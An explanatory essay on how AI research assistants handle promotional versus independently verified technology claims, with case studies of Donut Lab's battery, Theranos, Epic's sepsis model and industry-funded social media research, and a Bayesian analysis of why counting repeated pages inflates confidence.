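# Can AI research assistants separate promotional technology claims from independently verified ones?

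## What a research assistant does and what counts as verification

An AI research assistant is a program that searches for documents, reads them and writes an answer with citations. A large language model, which is software trained on an enormous body of text to produce writing, controls these steps. Companies sell a slower, more thorough kind under the name "deep research". *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, lists OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit among the products. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI pitched its version to people working in finance, science, policy and engineering, and to shoppers comparing cars or appliances. Many of these people will eventually ask whether a new technology works, and most of the pages about it may come from the company selling it.

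One such question is whether Donut Lab's battery lasts as long as the company says. Donut Lab, of Helsinki, spent 2026 promoting a "solid-state" battery, a term for one that carries charge through a solid instead of the liquid used in ordinary cells. Electrek's *Donut Lab solid-state battery* (2026) identifies two claims as the ones that matter: an energy density of 400 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) and a life of 100,000 cycles of full charge and discharge, or about 274 years at one cycle a day.

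### From the question to the answer

The model starts with what it retained from training. If its training text ended before January 2026, when Donut Lab unveiled the battery, it has no information about this product, though it probably has a good deal about how long batteries usually last. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills the gap. Software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model, which draws on both them and its training to write. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the method with a model that could look up passages of Wikipedia. That model wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model relying on its training alone.

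A basic RAG system uses whatever the retrieval software gives it. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with newer systems that plan the work, write their own search queries, explore the web and then compose a report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the process to three actions. The assistant can search, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets (the line or two of text under each result); fetch an address, which returns the page's text; or stop and write. The model chooses each action based on the record of earlier steps and their results. One model in the paper's tests averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task, depending on the set of questions.

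To check the battery's lifespan, an assistant might first search for the product's name and "cycle life". Donut Lab's *Independent test confirms energy density of Donut Battery* could appear high in the results, and an assistant that read only the snippet could easily treat it as evidence of a long lifespan. Opening the laboratory's own report would prevent that mistake. *Donut Battery V1.5 Energy Density Test* (Hentunen, 2026), written at VTT, Finland's national research laboratory, describes a test of one cell over two cycles and does not address lifespan.

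Yu and colleagues call this mistake surface-level skimming. They ran assistants on four sets of roughly a hundred hard search questions each and had another model, GPT-5, classify the errors. GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind today's best, skimmed in 20 of 100 cases on one set and in none on another. It stopped searching too early in 20 cases on the first set and 75 on the second. These rates vary too much for a single figure to summarize them. Early stopping matters a great deal for this kind of question because an assistant that quits after three searches without finding a test can report only that those searches found none, which is a much weaker finding than that no test exists.

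The assistant then weighs pages against each other. Yu and colleagues checked whether assistants relied on the first or most prominent source they found and left contradictions unresolved. They found this in 10 of 100 reports from one deep research system and 23 of 100 from a second. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, recalled that their early research agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce text to rank well in search engines, over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompt helped.

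Finally, the assistant writes its answer and attaches citations. OpenAI promised a "well-documented, verified answer", but a citation only lets a reader confirm that a page contains a statement. It doesn't show that the statement is true, so even a report with flawless citations can consist entirely of a company's claims about itself. In the same launch text, OpenAI warned that the product might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty.

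### Who gains, and who controls the test

A promotional claim is a statement about a technology made or paid for by a party that gains if people believe it. It may be true. Independent verification is a test of the claim by people who do not gain from the result and who control the test and its publication. Readers tend to overlook who has this control, as the VTT report illustrates.

There is no need to doubt VTT's instruments, and even Lambert (2026), who harshly criticises Donut Lab in *Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test*, calls the measurement legitimate. But Donut Lab supplied the cell, and VTT followed Donut Lab's test plan. VTT also stated on its website that Donut Lab had commissioned the measurements to support its product development and would publish the results itself. Under that arrangement, a company can choose which properties to measure and could withhold a disappointing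 report, though there is no evidence that Donut Lab withheld one. VTT may also rely on the customer to identify what it is testing. Hentunen (2026), in *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 5C Cycling Test of a Damaged Cell*, describes devices "which the customer identified as solid-state battery cells".

VTT and Donut Lab both call these tests independent. The tests were independent in the everyday sense, since the people reading the meter did not work for Donut Lab, but they do not meet the stricter definition. If an assistant copies the word "independent" from a headline, readers will probably assume the stricter meaning.

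### A ladder of evidence

Evidence for a technology claim ranges from a slogan to a result that several laboratories have reproduced. The levels differ mainly in who controls each step in producing the evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Who chooses the sample and method | Who decides whether the result appears |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Nobody: there is no test | The company |
| Demonstration staged by the company | The company | The company |
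| Company test with published data | The company, which discloses its choices | The company |
| Test paid for by the company | Usually the company; an outside laboratory measures | Usually the company |
| Test by outsiders with access | The outsiders | The outsiders |
| Replication by several groups | Each group for itself | Each group for itself |

Donut Lab's claims started at the lowest level of verification. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took them from a slick video released on January 4, before the CES technology show in Las Vegas.

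A staged demonstration adds some physical evidence. If a company charges a motorcycle in ten minutes in front of an audience, then, barring a trick, one motorcycle took one fast charge. The audience learns nothing about the battery's condition a year later, and may not know exactly what it is seeing. For example, Donut Lab had announced that Verge Motorcycles would deliver the first production vehicle with the battery in early 2026, but according to Lambert, the company's internal videos showed that the "production" motorcycles were pre-production units being used to refine the manufacturing process.

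OpenAI's launch text for deep research is a fair example of a company test with published data. OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, while its earlier o1 model scored 9.1%. It added a footnote to the deep research score, but not to the o1 score, disclosing the use of web browsing and programming tools, so readers can tell that the gap does not measure the model alone.

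The VTT report is far better evidence than a video, but only for what VTT measured. The laboratory weighed and measured the cell, discharged it over roughly ten hours at 25 °C, and calculated 409.3 Wh/kg from the second of two discharges. The cell was an "energy-optimised variant" of the one in VTT's earlier tests, which had covered fast charging, among other things. The cell that charges in minutes and the cell that stores 409 Wh/kg may therefore be different, and an assistant that merges the reports into one list of proven features would describe a product that nobody has tested. Donut Lab's chief executive, Marko Lehtimäki, also told Finnish media that a cell under test was not the one customers would receive.

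A laboratory test can verify very little when the company making the claim controls the sample. *Donut Lab really wants us to believe its 'miracle solid-state battery'* (Lambert, 2026) covers a report from a second laboratory, Intertek, that found only 3.4 parts per million of lithium. Intertek tested for just two elements, on a cell that Donut Lab had taken apart itself, so the result describes only the material Intertek received.

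The cover page of a test report often shows whether the test was independent of the manufacturer. *IAM and NMOT Testing of Mission Solar Energy MSE300SQ5T Module* (Zirzow, 2020) reports a commercial laboratory's measurements of a solar panel. Its cover lists the customer as Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research institution, though the report otherwise looks much like one a manufacturer might order. The laboratory tested only one panel and addressed narrow questions, such as how hot it runs.

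To replicate the battery's claimed lifespan, several laboratories would need to buy cells from different production batches and cycle them according to their own test plans. As of September 2026, no production vehicle on the road used the battery, so few cells were available to buy. Testing would also take years. VTT's March test ran at 5C, a rate that charges or discharges a cell in about twelve minutes. At that rate, 100,000 cycles without a pause would take 40,000 hours, or more than four and a half years. A claim of 100,000 cycles for a new cell is therefore almost certainly extrapolated from a shorter test, and a research assistant should find out how many cycles were actually completed.

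Several familiar credentials have no fixed place on this ladder. In peer review, specialists check a manuscript for flaws in the method and reasoning before a journal publishes it, but they rarely repeat the experiment. A company's peer-reviewed paper is therefore still a company test, though a better documented one. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new and not obvious, and do not normally measure a working sample. An award is only as reliable as the judges' testing, and they may not have tested anything. Customer testimonials come from people who have used the product, but the company picks which ones to print, and no customer has owned a new battery long enough to know how it ages.

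Certificates are the easiest to misread, because a real laboratory did run the tests. NTEK's *Lithium cell and battery test summary* records a pass on eight tests from a United Nations manual, including altitude, vibration, crushing and short circuit. These tests check whether a battery is safe to transport, so a cell that wore out after 100 charge cycles could still pass all of them.

### Whether a claim is true, who makes it and who has tested it

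Readers and assistants easily confuse whether a claim is true, who makes it, and whether anyone independent has tested it. For the battery's lifespan, only the last two questions have answers. Donut Lab claims 100,000 cycles. Five VTT reports had appeared by late March 2026, and Electrek pointed out that none of them addressed that figure. The September report added two cycles at a gentle rate. The claim is untested, which doesn't make it false. A sound answer would attribute the figure to Donut Lab and state that the search found no test of it. It could add that 100,000 cycles would be orders of magnitude beyond anything the industry has demonstrated, which is a reason to doubt the claim regardless of who makes it.

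Some true claims have no source except the company. OpenAI's launch text reported how deep research did on an internal set of expert-level tasks. Outsiders who lack those tasks cannot rerun the test. The results may be right, but only OpenAI was in a position to know. An assistant has no grounds for calling them false or presenting them as established, but it can tell the reader that they come from OpenAI.

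Critics can have an interest too. A short seller profits when a company's share price falls, and a competitor also gains if people disbelieve the company, so neither one's critique is independent verification. The critique is still worth considering, because a competitor may be one of the few people who understand the chemistry, and a short seller may publish documents that anyone can check. It makes sense to look for claims in the critique that a test could settle.

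The chairman of Svolt Energy, a rival battery maker, called the battery's other headline claim, 400 Wh/kg, "physically impossible", Electrek reported. At that point the claim was untested. VTT's reports had left out the cell's weight and dimensions, so nobody could calculate the figure from them. In June, *Startup’s ‘miracle’ solid-state battery actually uses lithium-ion chemistry* (Tyson, 2026) reported an outside measurement of under 300 Wh/kg. In September, VTT measured 409.3. An assistant that had written "impossible" in the spring, on a competitor's word, would have had to retract it. The two measurements need not conflict, since VTT's figure belongs to the energy-optimised variant and the lower one may belong to an earlier cell. But Donut Lab's original claim was about a battery ready for production vehicles, and no published test has shown 400 Wh/kg in one of those.

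## Ventures that wrote most of their own record

Nobody knows yet how Donut Lab's battery will turn out. Some older ventures started in a similar position, with many pages from the company and its admirers but no independent test. Outsiders eventually tested their claims, so we can ask what someone judging by the number of pages would have concluded just before the test.

### Theranos

Theranos was a private company that offered a wide range of tests on a tiny amount of blood from a finger prick, whereas ordinary laboratories draw blood from a vein. Investors had put in more than $800 million and valued the company at over $9 billion, Miliard reported in *Theranos results differed from Quest, LabCorp enough to impact care decisions*. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, publicly argued that people should be able to order as many blood tests as they liked.

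In January 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, looked for the research behind Theranos's claims. *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015) named seven publications that had carried information about the company, including The Wall Street Journal, Fortune, Forbes and Medscape. None was a peer-reviewed journal. Ioannidis also searched PubMed, the standard index of biomedical papers, and found only two articles by Theranos employees, both on unrelated subjects.

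John Ioannidis used the term "stealth research" for biomedical innovation that companies announce and newspapers cover but that never appears in the peer-reviewed literature. Wilson (2015) quotes him in *JAMA Questions Theranos’s Approach to Science* as saying that it creates "total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted". He allowed that such research might include "possibly brilliant ideas", so he was not claiming that Theranos's tests failed, but no public evidence would have let him judge whether they worked.

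Anyone who judged Theranos that January by the number of pages written about it would have come away with a very favourable view. Seven well-known outlets had covered the company, and a careless researcher could have added the two PubMed articles as "peer-reviewed research by Theranos scientists". Ioannidis got further because he asked what kind of document would exist if a company had reported a new blood test in the usual way, and then ran a simple search for it.

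Some months later another critic, Eleftherios Diamandis, head of clinical biochemistry at a Toronto hospital, questioned the company's claims about speed, cost, pain and the delivery of results, according to BioSpace's *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos’ Research*. He gave an expert opinion on whether the service was new, which left open whether the tests were accurate.

Theranos kept its machines in its own laboratories, so outsiders could not test them directly. But anybody in Phoenix, Arizona, could buy a Theranos blood test, which allowed a team from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York to study the company's results. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Schadt and Dudley, 2016) compared 22 common tests on 60 healthy adults at Theranos and at two large conventional laboratories, Quest and LabCorp. According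 to MD+DI (2016), the companies did not know about the study. Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the other two. BioPharma Dive gives the rates as 12.2% for Theranos, 8.3% for LabCorp and 7.5% for Quest.

Laboratories can set their own normal ranges, and a stricter range would produce more flags even from an accurate machine. The cholesterol results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's range. Theranos's total cholesterol figures were 9.3% lower on average, enough to affect whether a doctor prescribes medication. Some disagreement is also normal. Fifteen of the 22 measurements varied significantly between the services, and the time of day and the person tested also affected the results.

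Theranos called the Mount Sinai study "flawed and inaccurate" and complained that one author had not disclosed a potential conflict of interest. If the complaint was right, it counts against the study's independence, but the Mount Sinai team still chose the volunteers and the tests and decided to publish. When VTT measured Donut Lab's battery, Donut Lab itself made the equivalent decisions.

The comparison appeared in March 2016, after press coverage of Theranos had already become critical. In October 2015 The Wall Street Journal had reported that the company's main device, the Edison, gave inaccurate results and that Theranos did not use it for all its tests. Ioannidis lists the same newspaper among the outlets that had carried news of the company, so an outlet's reputation is a poor guide to whether a particular reporter checked anything. In January 2016 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid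 Services, the agency that oversees US clinical laboratories, said that some of the company's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety".

The most direct evidence was inside Theranos, and a search of public documents in January 2015 would not have found it. *Startup Ethics* recounts the trial testimony of Erika Cheung, who joined as a laboratory associate in October 2013. Before running a patient's vitamin D test, Cheung checked an Edison machine with a sample whose vitamin D level she knew. A reading more than two standard deviations from the known value counted as a failure, and the machine failed twice. An employee from research and development then deleted two readings as outliers, tested the patient's blood and sent out the result. Cheung testified that this happened frequently and that Theranos had no definition of an outlier.

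### Epic's sepsis model

Theranos had published nothing relevant. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' medical-records software. Epic had accuracy figures, but it made many of them available only to customers.

In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so a warning is most useful before doctors suspect sepsis. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

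The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an Epic representative said that the accuracy measurements were on the company's UserWeb, a site open to its customers. A member of the public, or a research assistant searching the open web, would have found mostly evidence that the model was popular. In early 2021 it had 170 customers running hundreds of hospitals, and some of them reported success with it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated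 Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Hundreds of installations may therefore reflect one vendor's sales and a single set of accuracy figures rather than independent confirmation from each hospital.

The first independent test came from the University of Michigan in 2021. Its researchers could run the test without Epic's help because the software had already been scoring their hospital's patients, and the hospital's records showed who had developed sepsis. Over roughly 38,500 hospitalizations, they found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, and only 12% of the alerts were correct.

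Epic objected that the hospital had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. The objection carries some weight for the count of false alarms but very little for the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds.

The better explanation is that Epic and Michigan measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong,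 but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

In a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, the model's AUC was 0.87, better than Epic had promised, when researchers counted every score from a patient's stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the test doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) suggests that the model had been picking up the doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered.

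Michigan's result didn't settle how well the model works either. Outside teams elsewhere got AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Someone who read only the 2021 headlines would have been too confident that the model never worked.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Its claimed AUC was 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source of that figure, so the claim had almost no public record behind it. It still held up across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, where the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site.

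| Who measured | Version | Which scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | Sepsis identified from billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
| University of Michigan, 2021 | 1 | Those before a clinician intervened | 0.63 |
| University of Michigan, 2024 | 1 | All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| University of Michigan, 2024 | 1 | Those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| University of Michigan, 2024 | 1 | Those before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
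| Epic | 2 | Epic's own validation at three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.82–0.92 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Those before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.80–0.90 |

The confirmation has limits. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour when a patient's blood count was not yet available. That removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another. Staff would also have to check 21 to 35 alerts to catch one sepsis case in the following 12 hours. The researchers did not examine whether fewer patients died.

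A second group ran version 2 silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so its scores could not influence the doctors. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC of 0.89 fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, another test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. So part of the old problem may remain, though much less of it.

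Of the cases here, Epic's claims about its second model come closest to being confirmed by outsiders. Outsiders could check them because customers could log the model's scores and compare them with their own patients' records. Dutta and colleagues add that Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the model. That openness doesn't extend to people who aren't customers.

Anyone summarizing the record can also confuse the two versions. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1. An assistant that cites the 2021 study and reports 0.63 as the accuracy of "Epic's sepsis model" is quoting an independent test of a version that many hospitals have since replaced. If it gives the 2026 results to a hospital still using version 1, it is again reporting results for the wrong version, this time in the company's favour.

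### Social media companies

A search for peer-reviewed papers exposed the gap in Theranos's record. The same search on Meta would be reassuring, because Meta publishes a good deal of research on its own platforms. Meta's researchers have reported that features of Facebook improve well-being, reduce inequality, increase voter turnout and help people grieve. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) accept that each of these findings may well be true, but they worry about the research that Meta chose not to publish, which outsiders cannot see.

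One example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues is a paper by Facebook employees reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. The bans came during a surge in hate speech around the 2020 protests. Hate speech then fell on every platform, so some of the decline would probably have happened without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from Facebook about an intervention that failed. They suspect that the company tried several interventions and published one that seemed to work, but they say outsiders cannot tell.

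Meta's researchers used a looser standard of statistical significance in an internal study of well-being than in work on the 2020 US election. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The well-being study accepted benefits at p < 0.1. In the election work, Meta and its academic collaborators found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who withdrew from the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After they applied a stricter correction for having tested many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076 and they reported no significant effect.

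The election researchers' correction was good practice. The problem is that under the looser rule from the well-being study, the same result would have counted as evidence that Facebook changes votes. Each paper looks respectable alone, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the difference.

Outsiders could partly check a study by X, then called Twitter, of whether fact-checking notes written by users slowed the spread of misleading posts. The company found that people shared a post less once it carried a note. But sharing fades naturally with time, and most of it had happened before the notes appeared. Later research found that this delay makes the notes much less effective. X may have accurately measured what it set out to measure, but a reader who wants to know how much misinformation the notes prevent needs the total amount of sharing, before and after a note appears.

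Some of the most damaging evidence about Meta came from leaks. Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal research on harms including Instagram's effect on teenagers' mental health. Four staff members later gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that Meta had hidden research on risks to children. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Leaks can reveal that a study exists, but they are not independent verification, because leakers choose what to release and the study is still the company's own.

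Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose examples that support their argument. The examples are still useful because readers can look up which dates, thresholds and measurements the researchers chose. The company's long list of papers in good journals would have looked like the opposite of Theranos's record to someone counting pages, but the company still controlled the evidence on the questions that mattered most to the public.

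### Why outsiders arrive late

A venture can write most of its own record without committing fraud. A company that has spent years on a blood test or a battery has good reason not to show competitors how it works, and publishing papers is not its business. Ioannidis thought that the main motive for stealth research was to develop products and services rather than to report discoveries. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of whether a product works, because companies have reason to be secretive in either case.

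Control of the data matters even more for software. An outside chemist can take a battery apart once it is on sale, but no outsider can buy a copy of Facebook that includes data on its users' behaviour. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scientists at technology companies usually work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish. A company can therefore withhold inconvenient results without falsifying any.

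Companies can also shape research they do not control. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds the scientists in a varied group whose views and methods already suit it, then leaves them alone. Each scientist works honestly, but those with funding publish more, win promotion and train students, so after some years the field leans toward the company's view. A reader would see no sign of this in the individual papers.

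Outsiders also have little incentive to test someone else's product. The Mount Sinai team needed volunteers, three sets of laboratory tests for each of them, and money from its institute, a family gift and the National Institutes of Health. Theranos responded with a hostile letter. The Stanford Daily reported that the company's lawyers also pressed Ioannidis to recant or soften his criticism, although he had not run any tests. He declined, but a younger researcher without a Stanford professorship might have agreed.

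Testing seems to happen where it takes little effort. For their 2024 study, the Michigan researchers could pull scores that the hospital's system had already generated. Even so, hospitals used Epic's first model for about three years before the first independent validation, and more than three years passed between the release of version 2 and the first large test at several health systems. In an editorial published with the 2021 study, authors at the University of California, San Francisco, and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to pay for data scientists who could do this work, and warned that more complex models might be too hard for hospitals to check by themselves.

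Because of these delays, a good product and a bad one will often have the same public record in the first years after a launch: announcements, coverage (some of it reprinted from press releases) and no outside test. Tests may also exist behind a customer login, as Epic's did. If an assistant searches for a test and finds none, that is therefore weak evidence against the product.

### How common this is

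Theranos was an extreme case, but it was not the only healthcare start-up to publish little research. Ioannidis and his colleagues later examined 47 healthcare "unicorns", start-ups worth at least $1 billion, of which 18 were still private and 29 had "exited", usually through a sale or a stock-market listing. In *Stealth research: lack of peer-reviewed evidence from healthcare unicorns* (2019), they argue that published research sets a minimum standard of transparency in healthcare that does not apply in the same way to the technology sector.

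The private companies had 425 papers on PubMed, 34 of them highly cited, and the exited companies had 413, 47 of them highly cited, according to MedCity News (2019). "Highly cited" meant at least 50 citations. Healthcare Dive reported that 10 of the 18 private companies and 12 of the 29 exited ones had no highly cited papers. The genetic-testing company 23andMe had 107 papers, while Outcome Health, GuaHao and Oscar Health had none, according to Muoio's *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data*. The researchers found no significant link between a company's valuation and how much it published.

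Citations are a rough measure because new papers have had little time to collect them. Some of these companies also have little need for medical research papers. Oscar Health sells insurance, and Zocdoc, which had one paper, books appointments. More importantly, the researchers counted papers that the companies had helped to write, so even a firm with a hundred of them may never have been independently tested.

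If nearly half of these companies had no highly cited paper, a lack of published research cannot by itself identify another company like Theranos. It does mean that investors' confidence is no substitute for published research.

The best measurements of how results differ when companies pay for research come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, pooled comparisons of drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 60 of every 100 unsponsored studies reported that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

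The gap is real but smaller than a cynic might expect, because many unsponsored studies also favour the product. Part of it might be innocent, since companies have reason to pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed. The reviewers, however, concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, though they rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low.

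Their most useful finding for a research assistant is that sponsored studies did no worse than others on most standard checks for bias, including how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. An assistant that graded studies by a methods checklist would therefore miss the tilt in sponsored studies. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, so reading the results before the conclusion offers some protection.

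Applying the Cochrane ratios directly to batteries or software would be a mistake, because the size of the effect could easily differ outside drug research. Drug companies must run trials that regulators will inspect, while a start-up with a promotional video faces no comparable requirement. For technology, researchers have mostly measured how often industry is involved, which is easier to measure than how much its involvement changes the results.

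*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the field behind the language models that run research assistants. At least one author had an industry affiliation on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.68% of all the papers had company authors alone. The rest of the industry papers had both company and university authors, so a university's name on a paper does not rule out a company's involvement. Bosten and Kleinberg counted employers but not grants, so the true share of papers with some industry connection is probably higher. They also stress that a conflict of interest does not mean that anyone acted on it.

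*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) searched public records and found that 49% of 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals had an author with ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A tie meant funding, collaboration or employment recent enough that the journal's rules would call for disclosure. These articles also drew about twice as much attention as the others, counting citations, news coverage and policy documents, so a search that favours prominent pages would tend to bring them up first.

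The 49% figure uses a broad definition of a tie. Past collaboration was the most common kind, and a grant from Google counts even if the paper is about Twitter. The same four researchers also wrote the 2025 critique of Meta, so the two works are not independent evidence of the problem. But others can check the records behind the count, and the team confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand.

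Only 20% of the articles mentioned an industry connection anywhere in their text. The researchers found ties in 42% of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests. An assistant that read only the disclosure statements would therefore miss more than half of the articles with ties. Looking up the authors' grants and past employers would catch more of them, but not all. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of the journals' academic editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a technology company had funded those editors.

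## How much a company's own claim should count

A company's involvement in a claim is a reason to discount it but not to ignore it, because companies with good products advertise them too. Readers can calculate the size of the discount with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provided they can estimate how likely the company would be to make the same claim if it were false. A research assistant doesn't need to show this calculation, but its conclusions should roughly match the result.

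### One claim on forty pages

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If a product has a 10% chance of working, the odds are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence supports the claim if this ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves the odds unchanged if the ratio is 1.

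Suppose that 10% of products of some type work, and that a company announces success with probability 0.95 if its product works and 0.80 if it doesn't. A company whose product doesn't work may announce success because its staff believe in the product or because it needs investors. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so the announcement raises the probability that the product works from 10% to about 12%.

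Suppose a search returns forty pages containing the claim: the company's website, its press releases and articles that repeat them. All forty come from one announcement, so the probability that the product works is still about 12%. A reader who treats each page as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 1.19 forty times. This raises the odds almost a thousandfold, to 107 to 1, and makes the reader about 99% sure that the product works.

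In a hypothetical group of 1,000 products, 100 work. Companies announce success for 95 of the 100 that work and for 720 of the 900 that don't. An independent laboratory then runs a test on the announced products that 80% of working products and 10% of non-working ones pass. As a result, 76 working and 72 non-working products pass, while 19 working and 648 non-working products fail. A product that passes therefore has a 76 in 148 chance of working, or about 51%. One that fails has a 19 in 667 chance, or about 3%.

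| Stage | Reader who counts one claim | Reader who counts forty |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% | 10% |
| After the forty pages | 12% | 99% |
| If the product then passes the test | 51% | 99.9% |
| If the product then fails the test | 3% | 96% |

The reader who counted forty claims is still 96% sure of the product after it fails its only independent test. That reader may have read the test report carefully and weighed it correctly. The mistake was in how they counted the claims, which had already made them too confident for one test to correct.

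The probability after a passed test is only 51% because non-working products were nine times as common to begin with, and the few that pass by luck are nearly as numerous as the working ones that pass. For a claim as far beyond the industry's record as Donut Lab's 100,000 cycles, a prior of 1% might be more sensible than 10%. An announcement and a passed test of the same quality would then raise the probability to only 9%.

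These inputs are all invented, and another reader could reasonably choose others. Counting pages would still produce an error with most other inputs. If the announcement had a likelihood ratio of just 1.05, the correct answer would stay just above 10%, but counting it forty times would give 44%.

### When the reader doesn't know how reliable the source is

Nobody can look up the 0.95 and 0.80 for a particular company. They combine two unknowns: whether the company reports its results reliably, and what it would say if it didn't. Bovens and Hartmann separated these unknowns for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). Their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) also applies the approach to witnesses.

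In the simplest version of their model, a source is either fully reliable, affirming a claim exactly when it is true, or fully unreliable, giving an answer unrelated to the truth. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable source says yes, then the source affirms a true claim with probability r + (1 − r)a and a false claim with probability (1 − r)a. Setting r to 0.15 and a to 0.94 gives the 0.95 and 0.80 of the example. So the reader in the example gives the company a 15% chance of being reliable and expects it to say yes almost every time if it isn't.

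The announcement should also lower the reader's trust in the company. The reader thought the product had a 10% chance of working, and a reliable company would announce success only if it did work. An unreliable company would probably announce success either way. The probability that the company is reliable therefore falls from 15% to just under 2%, even though the probability that the product works rises slightly.

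Once a company has decided to promote a product, it repeats its claim on purpose, so forty pages of repetition add no evidence and belief in the product should stay at 12%. The repetitions would count for something if an unreliable source chose its answer afresh each time. It would then say no about 6% of the time, so forty yeses in a row would be some evidence that the source was reliable, and belief in the product would rise to about 25%.

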